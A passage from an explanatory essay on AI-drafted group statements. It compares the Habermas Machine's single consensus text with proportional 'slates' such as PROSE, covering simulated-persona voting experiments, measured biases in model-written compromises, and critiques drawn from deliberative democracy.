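The main drawback is the time it takes participants. If a hundred participants each wrote one statement and the slate had five more, everybody would have to rate 105 texts. Organisers could ask each person to rate only some of them, and earlier research has studied how to choose representative statements from incomplete votes. But the organisers would then be less certain of finding every violation.

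The safeguard also has gaps. Participants' own statements may be weak alternatives to the generated ones, because people write them to express their own view rather than to attract support. In the predicted ratings, people preferred a generated statement to another participant's about three times out of four, so a slate could pass because nobody had written a good alternative. The vote also measures whether people like a statement, so a statement containing an invented reason would still pass if enough people approved of it.

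Small groups get the least help. If the model had left out the roof and only four cyclists cared, those four would be too few to reject the slate. To protect small groups, organisers would need to ask each person whether their matched statement gets anything wrong, and correct it even if only one person objects.

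## Tests with simulated participants

Real people have limited patience for rating statements. Members of a Habermas Machine group ranked four at a time, and few people would willingly rank a hundred. A language model that plays the participants can rank as many as researchers like, and researchers can rerun the same group under a different voting rule. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) adds that simulated groups let designers refine a procedure before real people use it. Its case study found it feasible to fine-tune models to stand in for particular people in consensus-finding.

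The drawback is that every result depends on how well the model portrays people.

### A hundred voters, a hundred statements

Chooi and colleagues use critical epsilon to measure how far a statement falls short of the proportional veto core. It depends on how everyone ranks every alternative, so they needed complete rankings. They took their voters from a published set of 1,000 invented Americans, of whom 815 are adults. Each persona is a list of details, and one describes a 72-year-old Catholic Republican nurse who collects vintage medical equipment.

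For each of six topics, the researchers drew ten electorates of 100 personas each. Three of the topics were divisive (abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare) and three were less so (policing, the environment and trust in elections). OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote one statement from each persona's perspective, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would.

When models had to rank all the statements at once, they often gave nearly the same ranking for very different personas or copied the order of the list. Asking gpt-5-mini to score the statements instead could work just as badly. In one test, its rankings almost exactly reversed the order of presentation, with a correlation of −0.987. The researchers finally had gpt-5-mini pick each persona's ten favourite and ten least favourite statements, then repeat this with the rest. This produced 98 different rankings for 100 personas that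 were almost unrelated to the original order.

Rankings can differ without being accurate. When gpt-5-mini reasoned for longer about the same task, its new rankings had a correlation of 0.80 with the old ones, so a persona's preferences depended partly on the model's reasoning setting.

Each voting rule then saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, and had to choose one of those 20. The researchers scored its choice against the full 100 voters and 100 statements. They drew four such samples from each electorate, which gives about 40 trials per topic. These are the results for abortion:

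| Rule | How it chooses | Mean critical epsilon | Trials below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | All voters wear down their least favourite remaining statement at the same speed, and the last one left wins | 0.0008 | 95% |
| Borda count | Statements earn points for their place in each ranking | 0.0075 | 88% |
| Schulze rule | Uses head-to-head majorities | 0.0108 | 75% |
| Instant runoff | Repeatedly removes the statement with the fewest first choices | 0.0203 | 65% |
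| Random choice | Ignores the votes | 0.0609 | 58% |
| Plurality | Picks the statement with the most first choices | 0.0865 | 45% |

Lower scores are better. (One sentence in the paper reverses this, contradicting the paper's own definition.) With 100 voters and 100 equally weighted statements, the smallest possible score above zero is 0.01, so the last column shows how often each rule chose a statement in the veto core.

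The five voting rules ranked in the same order on all six topics. The Schulze rule's choice was inside the core in three-quarters of the abortion trials. Its average score on that topic comes entirely from the remaining trials, the worst of which scored above 0.14. This fits the complaint by Chooi and colleagues that the rule often treats minorities well but isn't guaranteed to.

Plurality did worse than random choice on every topic. With 20 voters and 20 statements, a statement may win with only three or four first-choice votes, and plurality doesn't count how the other voters rank it.

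The comparison favours some rules. Veto by consumption always picks a statement from the veto core of the sample it is given, which gives it an advantage when the test is membership in the full core. Borda may also benefit from this measure, because extra copies of a statement can change both Borda's result and the veto core. The Habermas Machine's designers chose the Schulze rule to avoid this effect, so they could reasonably object to the measure.

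The statements also made the task easier. Each persona was prompted to write a "bridging statement" based on common ground, so the rules were choosing between compromises. On every topic except abortion, even a random statement averaged only about 0.01. Real opinions are usually less conciliatory, and a bad rule could produce worse results with them.

The researchers checked the ranking of the rules on real votes from four public datasets, including Polish local elections, the Eurovision Song Contest and people's rankings of Habermas Machine statements. The rules came in the same order, so the order is unlikely to be an artifact of gpt-5-mini. In this check, however, the rules were applied to every vote rather than to a sample.

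### Letting the model write the winner

Chooi and colleagues also had a GPT model write a new common-ground statement, with varying amounts of information about the voters. Gpt-5-mini then placed the new text in each persona's ranking. They repeated the experiment with electorates of one political leaning, after a keyword search of the personas' ideologies had found 255 conservatives and 431 progressives. The mean critical epsilons on abortion were:

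| Source of the statement | Mixed voters | Conservatives only | Progressives only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 | 0.0185 |
| Model, given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 | 0.0095 |
| Model, given the statements and 20 voters' rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 | 0.0055 |
| Model, given descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 | 0.0058 |
| Random statement from outside the electorate's 100 | 0.0700 | 0.1360 | 0.2205 |
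| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0013 | 0.0000 |

With mixed voters, the statement the model generated when given the rankings scored 0.0030 on abortion, better than the choice of any voting rule except veto by consumption. The paper concludes that generated statements beat several standard rules, including Schulze. But on the Electoral College, healthcare, the environment and trust in elections, the Schulze rule's choice scored better than any of the generated statements.

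More information did not always help either. When the model had to select one of the 100 existing statements on abortion, it averaged 0.0013 from the text alone. When it also received 20 voters' rankings, its average worsened to 0.0593, about the same as a random choice. So a designer can't assume a model will use votes well just because the prompt includes them.

In the first row of the table, a model given no information about the mixed voters scored 0.0103, about the same as the Schulze rule with 20 ballots. Chooi and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that a language model's idea of common ground agrees with the veto core. But a GPT model also simulated the voters. If the writing model and the simulated voters share assumptions about what reasonable people accept, the writing model will appear to predict the voters' views well.

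### Whose middle ground?

The results for conservative voters are far worse. A score of 0.28 could mean that 78 of the 100 voters all prefer the same 50 statements to the one the model wrote. Three of the four generated statements did worse, on average, than a statement picked at random from outside the electorate. Descriptions of the voters helped most, but the average was still 0.1065. The paper calls this ten times the veto rule's score, but the gap is more than tenfold on every topic and about 80-fold on abortion.

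The instructions may partly explain this. The prompt called for "a reasonable middle ground that could satisfy diverse perspectives", whoever the voters were. A model that follows this literally will aim for the middle of the national debate about abortion, which differs from the middle of a group of conservatives. This should also have hurt the model with progressives, but the topic-only statement scored 0.0185 with them. The model's default compromise on abortion therefore seems to be close to what the progressive personas already accept.

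The lean varies by topic. Statements written from the topic alone also suited progressives much better on the environment (0.0035 against 0.0843) and somewhat better on policing. They suited conservatives slightly better on healthcare, and both groups about equally well on the other two topics.

This is a practical problem for drafting group statements. Suppose a rural council asks its residents about land use, and most of them share a view that is unusual nationally. A model could write a text that looks balanced but misses the views of both the local majority and the local minority. Reading the residents' opinions might not fix this, since the model in the experiment did badly with conservatives even after reading 20 of their statements. The Habermas Machine's writing model learned from statements that participants had rated highly, which might make it better at reflecting a group's views,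 but this experiment didn't include it.

The veto rule did well in both one-sided electorates, partly because it chose from statements that the electorate's own personas had written. If a single model had written all the drafts around a middle position that didn't match the electorate's, a veto rule could only have picked the least bad of them.

### Writing for the least satisfied person

Chooi and colleagues mostly compare ways of choosing between finished texts. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Carter Blair and Kate Larson apply a fairness objective while the text is being written. Their simulated participant is a language model prompted with one person's opinion. The more probable that model finds a statement, the more satisfied the person counts as being. They then apply the Rawlsian rule, under the name egalitarian welfare, and aim for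 the statement *X* whose lowest score is highest:

$$\text{EW}(X) = \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \beta \log \pi_i(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the *t*-th token (a word or piece of a word), $s_{t-1}$ is the text before it, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that person *i*'s model gives that token. The statement is $\ell$ tokens long, and β is a positive constant that only sets the scale. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so a score closer to zero is better.

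The program can't score every possible statement, so it searches for a good one. One method looks a few tokens ahead before choosing the next one. Another, beam search, keeps several partial drafts and drops the weakest. Blair and Larson report that these searches improved the result for the worst-off simulated participant, compared with baselines that included a rebuilt Habermas Machine.

This result is expected when a method pursues the objective directly and the same simulated participants supply the scores. However, the scores may not measure agreement. A person's model may assign a sentence low probability because of its style, and a dull sentence that anybody might write can get a high probability from everyone's model.

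The researchers also compared fairness objectives in a much smaller artificial world, where a statement is four tokens long and each token has three options, so a program can check all 81 possible statements. The participants are random lists of numbers, and a setting called polarisation controls how strongly they prefer some tokens to others. The researchers looked for groups that could do better with their proportional share of the probability. They found none at any level of polarisation when a lottery maximized Nash welfare, the product of everyone's expected satisfaction. They did find such groups when the program chose a statement uniformly at random or always chose the one with the highest total satisfaction. These results confirm the theorem about Nash welfare, but the participants have no opinions in any ordinary sense.

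### PROSE against simpler methods

Boehmer and colleagues tested PROSE, which writes a slate within a word limit, on text by real people and simulated only their reactions. Three of the four datasets contain 80 online drug reviews each. Two cover a birth control pill and one covers the weight-loss drug Contrave. The researchers balanced the reviewers' scores because more than 70% of the weight-loss reviewers had given the drug a 9 or 10, which would have made a slate for them too easy to write. Every score from 1 to 10 is equally common in the weight-loss set and one birth control set, while the other birth control set has only scores of 1, 2, 5, 9 and 10. The fourth dataset contains comments by 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The researchers selected these people by hand so that their suggestions overlapped.

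GPT-4o then judged, from 1 to 6, how well each person's matched statement captured their opinion. The judging prompt differed from the one PROSE uses to predict ratings, so that PROSE would not be marking its own work. These are the average scores:

| Method | Birth control, even scores | Birth control, selected scores | Weight-loss drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSE | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
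| PROSE with five statements of any length | 3.05 | 3.11 | 3.20 | 2.76 |
| One statement per cluster of similar people | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

PROSE has the highest average in every column. Of its 16 leads over other methods, 14 are statistically significant at the 5% level, and both exceptions are in the weight-loss set. Its lead over the two single prompts may be understated, because the researchers matched people to the single prompts' slates to maximize the judge's scores but kept PROSE's own matching. They estimate that rematching would raise PROSE's average by about 15%.

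In the weight-loss set, a model that had read no reviews scored 3.15, and one that had read all 80 scored 2.75. Because the researchers had spread the scores evenly, a model could probably do well there by inventing a range of typical reviews. Bowling Green is a better test of whether a slate reflects particular people. The topic-only slate there included an imaginary resident who thinks the city is fine as it is and people complain too much, and it had the lowest average of the five slates.

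Boehmer and colleagues also tested for violations of balanced justified representation (BJR), which is violated when a large enough group has a valid claim to a different statement. From each run, they sampled 100 statements that PROSE had written and counted how many would give some group such a claim. The share was 5% to 19% for PROSE and 13% to 68% for the other methods. The test probably favours PROSE, which had already evaluated many of these statements without choosing them. A single valid claim violates BJR, so none of PROSE's slates satisfied it under the judge's scores and PROSE's own matching.

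Another of their simulations shows how easily errors in the ratings can cause violations. It uses no language model. Each participant is a list of positions on five issues, so a program can calculate everyone's true ratings and then add errors. Without errors, neither the thorough search that the theorem covers nor a less thorough one like PROSE's produced a violation in 100 trials. With modest errors, the thorough search produced violations in 45 trials and the less thorough one in 65. With larger errors, nearly every trial had a violation. The violations were still much smaller than the worst the theorem allows.

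Boehmer and colleagues cite the scores of the lowest-scoring participants as evidence that PROSE serves minorities. At the 25th percentile, participants scored 3.0 to 3.1 with PROSE and 2.0 to 2.8 with the other methods. But a person with a low score does not necessarily hold a minority opinion. They may have written about a popular view in unusual detail.

The Bowling Green slate gives more direct evidence. Six of its 19 statements are about traffic, while school bullying, arts education and resources for pets get one each. Boehmer and colleagues explain that PROSE often finds a long statement with slightly too little support, then accepts a shorter one that takes away some of the long statement's supporters. By the time the approval level drops, the long statement can no longer qualify, and PROSE writes another short one for the people who remain. The traffic camp therefore gets its share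 of the words, but split across six statements.

### The minorities a model can imagine

A persona's opinions come from its labels. If the description says "Catholic" and "Republican", gpt-5-mini generates a view of abortion that it associates with those words. Real dissenters often hold views that don't follow from such labels, like a Catholic Republican who wants abortion to remain legal because of something that happened to her sister. The conservative electorate was even cruder because the keyword search counted libertarians as conservatives, and many libertarians think the government should stay out of abortion.

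A simulation can only include concerns that the model generates. In the courtyard example, if the model never generated a neighbour who can't walk far, it would write no statement about her parking space, and no simulated voter would object if the winning text left the space out. That text could still have a critical epsilon of zero, because the score compares it only with the statements in the simulation.

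Boehmer and colleagues warn that a language model may distort a slate by predicting people's ratings wrongly, or by writing too many or too few statements for some viewpoints. Errors are harder to detect when the same model writes the statements and predicts the ratings, because the simulated minority may approve of a text that real members of that minority would reject. Simulated voters who rank statements too similarly also make agreement look easier to reach than it is.

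None of these simulations includes feedback from the people portrayed on whether the personas are accurate. A researcher could recruit real voters who fit the personas' descriptions, have them rank a few of the same statements, and compare their rankings with the personas' rankings, separately for people with common and uncommon views. If the model's errors were larger for people with uncommon views, a low average critical epsilon would be weak evidence of how well the statements represented them.

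## Arguments for agreement and for proportional coverage

Better tests could measure how well each system does its own job, but a group would still have to decide whether to ask for one shared text or several. That choice depends on what the text is for and how the members want to treat people who disagree.

### Decisions with room for only one answer

In the early 2000s, Americans began to object to how their country allocated donated kidneys. The system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and ignored medical urgency. Tessler and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the public consultations that followed. The process took 20 years and many rounds of feedback, and it led to a new ten-factor formula that doctors and patient groups praised.

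A slate could have helped in the early rounds by showing which objections people had and how common each was. It couldn't have settled which rule to use, because a transplant service has to apply one rule at a time. The thirty households have the same problem, because they can't use the same ground for both parking and vegetable beds.

The *Science* article on the Habermas Machine calls agreement "a prerequisite to act collectively", a phrase that *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticizes. The phrase is too strong, since parliaments often pass laws that nearly half their members oppose. A more modest claim is easier to defend: when everyone has to live with the result, a text that the losing side can accept is worth some effort, even if the majority could have won without it.

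People can also accept a text without sharing every view in it. Suppose the courtyard statement reads: "Most of us want plants. Those who park here would lose something they rely on, so we propose planting the sunny half and keeping four spaces." A driver who wanted six spaces might still sign, because the statement mentions her loss and keeps four of the spaces. Tessler and colleagues expect different views to persist after deliberation, but they think people can endorse a text they partly disagree with if the process was fair.

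This is a good argument for a kind of text that the Habermas Machine isn't specifically designed to write. Nothing in its training or voting rule requires a draft to mention a disagreement. Participants in the experiments also rated whether they personally agreed with the statement, so a high rating could come from a driver who thinks the text is fair or from one who no longer wants to park. Researchers could distinguish the two by also asking, "Does this statement treat your view fairly?"

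### Participation, equality and deliberation

The 2026 paper makes a broader case using the political scientist James Fishkin's trilemma. Democratic processes should include as many people as possible, count everyone equally and let people think the issues through, but these goals conflict. A national vote achieves the first two without requiring discussion. Online forums are open and full of argument, but organised interests can dominate them. Deliberative polls combine equality with real discussion, but they are hard to run for large groups.

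Tessler and colleagues ask whether AI mediation could ease the conflict. The Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, while human mediators took several minutes, and in principle it could work with very large groups. It gives each member one vote in the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues suggest that AI could also improve the quality of deliberation by supplying trustworthy information.

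The claim about participation is the least tested of the three. Even the 200 members of the virtual citizens' assembly met in small groups. Faster drafting also doesn't save participants much time, because they still have to write, read, rank and criticise. The critique stage could also mean less in a large group, because a dissenter among 5,000 people couldn't tell whether the model had used her critique, while one critique out of five is hard to overlook.

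Giving each member one vote is also less equal than it appears, because a model predicts the votes. Tessler and colleagues want the predictions to be equally accurate for everyone and to meet a minimum standard for each person. One remedy they discuss is to use a range of possible preferences for each member instead of a single best guess, so that the count reflects the model's uncertainty about each person. They acknowledge that this wouldn't fully correct a model that is biased against some members.

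They limit their claim about deliberation by assuming that collecting opinions and managing live discussion happen outside the machine, perhaps with human moderators or other AI systems. Most published criticism of the machine concerns the parts of deliberation that this leaves out.

### Does deliberation have to end in agreement?

Palomo Hernández argues that DeepMind misread Habermas when it named the machine after him. On his account, Habermas asks people to be open to agreement, which means arguing in good faith instead of trying to impose a position, but doesn't require them to reach it. In 2022 Habermas described consensus as "unattainable". A discussion can succeed even if the parties learn only that their positions are irreconcilable. Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine can't succeed in this way, because it fails if there is no final agreement.

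The Schulze rule picks a winner from any set of drafts, even if the members dislike them all, and "we have no common position" is never on the ballot. However, members also rate their agreement, so organisers can tell when the winning draft lacks support. Bakker and colleagues reported how often their 2022 system failed to win over every member. Organisers could decide in advance to publish no group statement if either side's ratings are too low. Adding "no common position" to the ballot would be simpler but would help minorities less, since a majority that liked its draft could vote that option down.

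Palomo Hernández also objects that the machine treats its final text as closed to further debate. Little in the design supports this. The experiments stopped after one round of critiques, but Tessler and colleagues say the process could continue for more rounds. A council that adopted a statement could also reopen the question the following year, as with any other decision.

He also criticizes the machine as utilitarian, saying it chooses whatever statement gives the group the most total satisfaction. This describes the 2022 system, which averaged predicted agreement. The Habermas Machine uses rankings and majorities instead, so a minority can still lose, but because it is outvoted.

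Part of the criticism also applies to proportional coverage. Both systems try to satisfy the preferences people bring, whereas deliberative democrats want people to examine those preferences by giving one another reasons. Tessler and colleagues can point out that participants changed their views. Palomo Hernández replies that these changes came from a text designed to be acceptable, without any argument between peers. The opinion-exposure experiment partly supports him, because groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But those participants couldn't answer each other, so the experiment doesn't show how a real argument would have affected their views.

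Palomo Hernández argues that the people deliberating should control the agenda. This complaint applies more to the experiments than to the machine, since he concedes that the machine could work with questions the participants had chosen. In the experiments, a model wrote questions from a set of examples, one of which asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read, and the researchers removed questions likely to provoke offensive comments.

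### People who never meet

The most apt objection to the machine is that its participants never speak to one another. An article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, argues that disagreements and emotional responses help people understand the values behind a position, and that the machine instead treats participants as isolated processors of information. A driver and the gardeners might read in a group statement that some residents need to park, but they would learn more about each other if they talked and she explained why she can't walk from the next street.

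*Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds a political version of this objection. Technosolutionism is the habit of treating political problems as technical ones. In his own article, Palomo Hernández notes that the machine has no place for parties, unions or associations, which connect small groups of citizens with the wider public. A residents' association could submit an opinion, but it would count as one more member.

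Tessler and colleagues can reply that the machine is only one part of a larger process. For example, an assembly could discuss an issue for a weekend and then use the machine to draft its conclusions. That would answer much of the objection, but their experiments tested the machine without that discussion, so the results don't show whether the combination works.

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is less hostile. He accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it implies. The session on compulsory voting illustrates the first worry, because the winning statement included a policy that no member had suggested. The members may have come to support the policy, or they may have accepted it as part of the best text available.

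In a letter that MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may trust the machine because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method, and they call for research on how this affects outcomes. This concern applies to the machine as built, because participants couldn't see the simulated election. A dissenter who thinks the algorithm is neutral might give way to it more easily than she would to a person in the same role.

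### Can a popular text hide a conflict?

Critics also suspect that a system that rewards endorsement will learn to conceal disagreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) warns of a shallow consensus that ignores conflicts between values.

Vague writing can conceal a conflict, but Dong and colleagues' analysis of the citizens' assembly suggests that it doesn't win dissenters over.

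A precise text can also hide a conflict by leaving it out, and this version of the objection still stands. A statement might specify four parking spaces, and everyone might sign it, even though it doesn't mention that the drivers think the gardeners had no right to take any. The ambiguity scores wouldn't detect this omission, because the proposal is clear. The machine also hasn't been proven better than amateur mediators at including the minority's view.

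### A place that the majority can't vote away

The main argument for a slate is that a minority can be represented without winning a vote. In the Habermas Machine, a dissenter's influence depends on the model writing a draft that includes her concern, and often on the majority being divided. Under balanced justified representation (BJR), a large enough group is entitled to representation on the slate even if the rest of the population outvotes it.

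Readers also learn more from a slate than from a single statement. The abortion slate showed roughly how common each side's view was and stated each in terms that its holders recognised. A single statement would have needed wording that covered both sides, or it would have left one out.

A slate addresses only one of Palomo Hernández's complaints, because it can leave a disagreement unresolved. Its contributors still write alone and never argue with one another, and those in the abortion study had no chance to respond to the result.

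Tessler and colleagues make a related criticism of Polis and Remesh, two online platforms where people submit statements and vote on each other's. They argue that such tools can't do much with the content of what people write and may miss the reasoning behind it. Generative social choice partly addresses this criticism because its model takes people's reasons as input and can include them in the statements, but a statement on a slate doesn't have to respond to the others.

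### What a slate leaves undecided

The most obvious objection to a slate is that it doesn't decide anything. The gardeners can read the drivers' statement and still plant over every parking space. The final vote that Fish and colleagues propose doesn't change this, because it tests whether the slate represents people and doesn't choose between its statements. Defenders can reply that informing a decision is a separate job from making one, and that whoever decides can no longer claim not to have known what the minority thought. The slate then makes a minority's views visible but doesn't protect its interests.

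Officials can ignore a group statement, even one that everybody signed. Nyhan and Titiunik's commentary *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024) appeared in the same issue of *Science* as the Habermas Machine article, and its title applies to both consensus and proportional coverage.

The size of the slate is a political choice too. An organiser who prefers not to hear from the drivers could choose a number of statements that leaves them just short of a claim to one. Comparing slates of several sizes doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to judge which fits best. Someone also has to set the word limit in PROSE. For a similar problem in a different system, Zaghouani suggests that facilitators and participants' representatives agree on the permitted range of settings before deliberation begins and sign a record of it. Slate organisers could fix the size in the same way, before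 anyone knows which groups would fall below the threshold.

Groups below the threshold would still have no claim to a place on the slate. They might do better with a single group statement, because one person can write a critique alone. The neighbour who can't walk far is one person in thirty, too few to claim a place on a slate of five. She can still ask for an exception in a group statement, and the others lose little by agreeing. However, nothing requires the machine to include it.

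Slates may also present people as fixed blocs. Process 1 matches each participant to a single statement that confidently expresses one view, so someone who wants trees and also needs to park is represented as caring about only one of them. Palomo Hernández criticizes the Habermas Machine for overlooking how people's loyalties and identities shift and diverge, but the criticism fits slates better, because the machine at least gives people a second round in which to respond.

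One defence of slates is that matching each person to one statement helps to prove proportionality and avoid vague text, and organisers don't have to publish the matches. To avoid suggesting that participants form separate blocs, organisers could print beside each statement how many of the people matched to other statements also rated it highly. They could also repeat the exercise after a public debate to show which views had changed.

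### Which text suits which job

| Task | Better fit | What to publish with it |
|---|---|---|
| A joint recommendation that members will have to carry out | Group statement | Endorsement on each side of the question, and any remaining objections |
| A report to a legislature | Slate | The share of people each statement represents |
| A map of opinion | Longer slate, with repeated views printed once | Views too rare to claim a place |

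The case for a slate is strongest when someone outside the group has the authority to decide. Legislators who receive a single compromise don't learn what each side gave up for it, and a minister could quote it as though the public had demanded it. If legislators receive several statements and the level of support for each, they make the compromise themselves, and voters can hold them responsible for it.

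The people who write a joint recommendation also have to live by it, so they need one consistent text. A housing cooperative, for example, can't send its members five contradictory sets of rules. Publishing separate endorsement figures for the minority would at least show whether the text is a compromise or the majority's view in polite language.

Neither aim is perfectly suited to mapping opinion. A proportional slate may repeat a popular view, as the abortion slate did, when the reader wants to see the range of positions. *AI and Democratic Publics* uses the term "lossy representations" for small assemblies that stand in for the public, and compares them to photographs that keep the main features and blur some details. A slate of five statements is lossy in the same sense, so anyone who uses it as a map should know roughly how large a group has to be for its view to appear.

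### Using a slate before a group statement

A group could use both, starting with a slate to find out which views exist and then drafting one statement that takes them into account. Each statement from Process 1 represents an equal share of the people, so the Habermas Machine could treat five statements as five members with one vote each. In the example of the thirty households, the gardeners would get three votes, and the cyclists and the drivers would get one each.

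This would make the second step manageable for a large population, but the three gardening votes could still defeat the other two whenever they agreed. Errors would also build up, because the writing model would work from texts that another model had written for groups of people, and it couldn't recover a concern missing from the slate. It would be safer to give the writing model the original opinions as well, and to use the slate as a checklist for the final text.

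Neither the Habermas Machine experiments nor the slate studies tried this sequence. Zaghouani sets out a similar process in detail, as a blueprint rather than a trial. The first step groups people's contributions by similarity and displays the groups without looking for agreement. The second drafts a joint statement that must cover the main groups, include at least one minority criticism and have a line that names any unresolved conflict. In the third, people decide whether to ratify the text and can veto it. The system chooses between drafts by maximizing

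$$\alpha \cdot \text{Endorse} + \beta \cdot \text{Coverage} + \gamma \cdot \text{Diversity} - \delta \cdot \text{Erasure}$$

Endorse is the predicted support for a draft, and Coverage measures how closely the draft's text matches each group's contributions. Diversity measures the same match for minority groups only, and Erasure is a penalty for omitting important criticisms. The four weights set how much each term counts. If the last three weights were zero, the system would optimize only for predicted support.

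Zaghouani also wants each clause to carry a record of the contributions behind it. The system would test that record by removing a contribution, regenerating the text and checking what changed. Participants, including a lone dissenter, could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, which neither existing system allows. People in smaller groups would get slightly more challenges. Under the suggested formula, each person would get 3 + 2(1 − *p*) challenges per round, where *p* is their group's share of participants, so someone in a group of 10% would get 4.8 and someone in a group of 60% would get 3.8.

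The blueprint has two weaknesses as a way of combining the approaches. Its first step, sorting contributions into clusters, doesn't guarantee any group a proportional place, although a slate could replace that step. It also measures coverage by text similarity, and its suggested rule is to flag a group as under-represented when the best match scores below 0.7. Blair and colleagues found that a statement of the opposite opinion could score 0.87, so a draft could contradict a minority and still count as covering it. Zaghouani recommends that human raters assess how well the text represents people, which could catch such mistakes.

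Two existing projects resemble parts of the sequence. In deliberative polls, an expert panel answers a slate of participants' questions, but no joint statement follows. Low and colleagues had participants' agents rank a varied set of drafts for a single statement, but AI judges rated the winning drafts as less representative than a statement from one model call, even when the drafts favoured minority positions. Collecting diverse views first may therefore give a minority little benefit if an ordinary vote still picks the final text.

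A group could also reverse the order, as courts do when they publish a majority judgment followed by the dissents. It would adopt one statement, then ask those who did not endorse it for their reasons and turn these into a short slate of statements. Because the slate would represent only the dissenters, a much smaller group could claim a statement. If ten of the thirty households rejected the courtyard plan and the slate had five statements, the two households that wanted a chicken coop would be enough to claim one.
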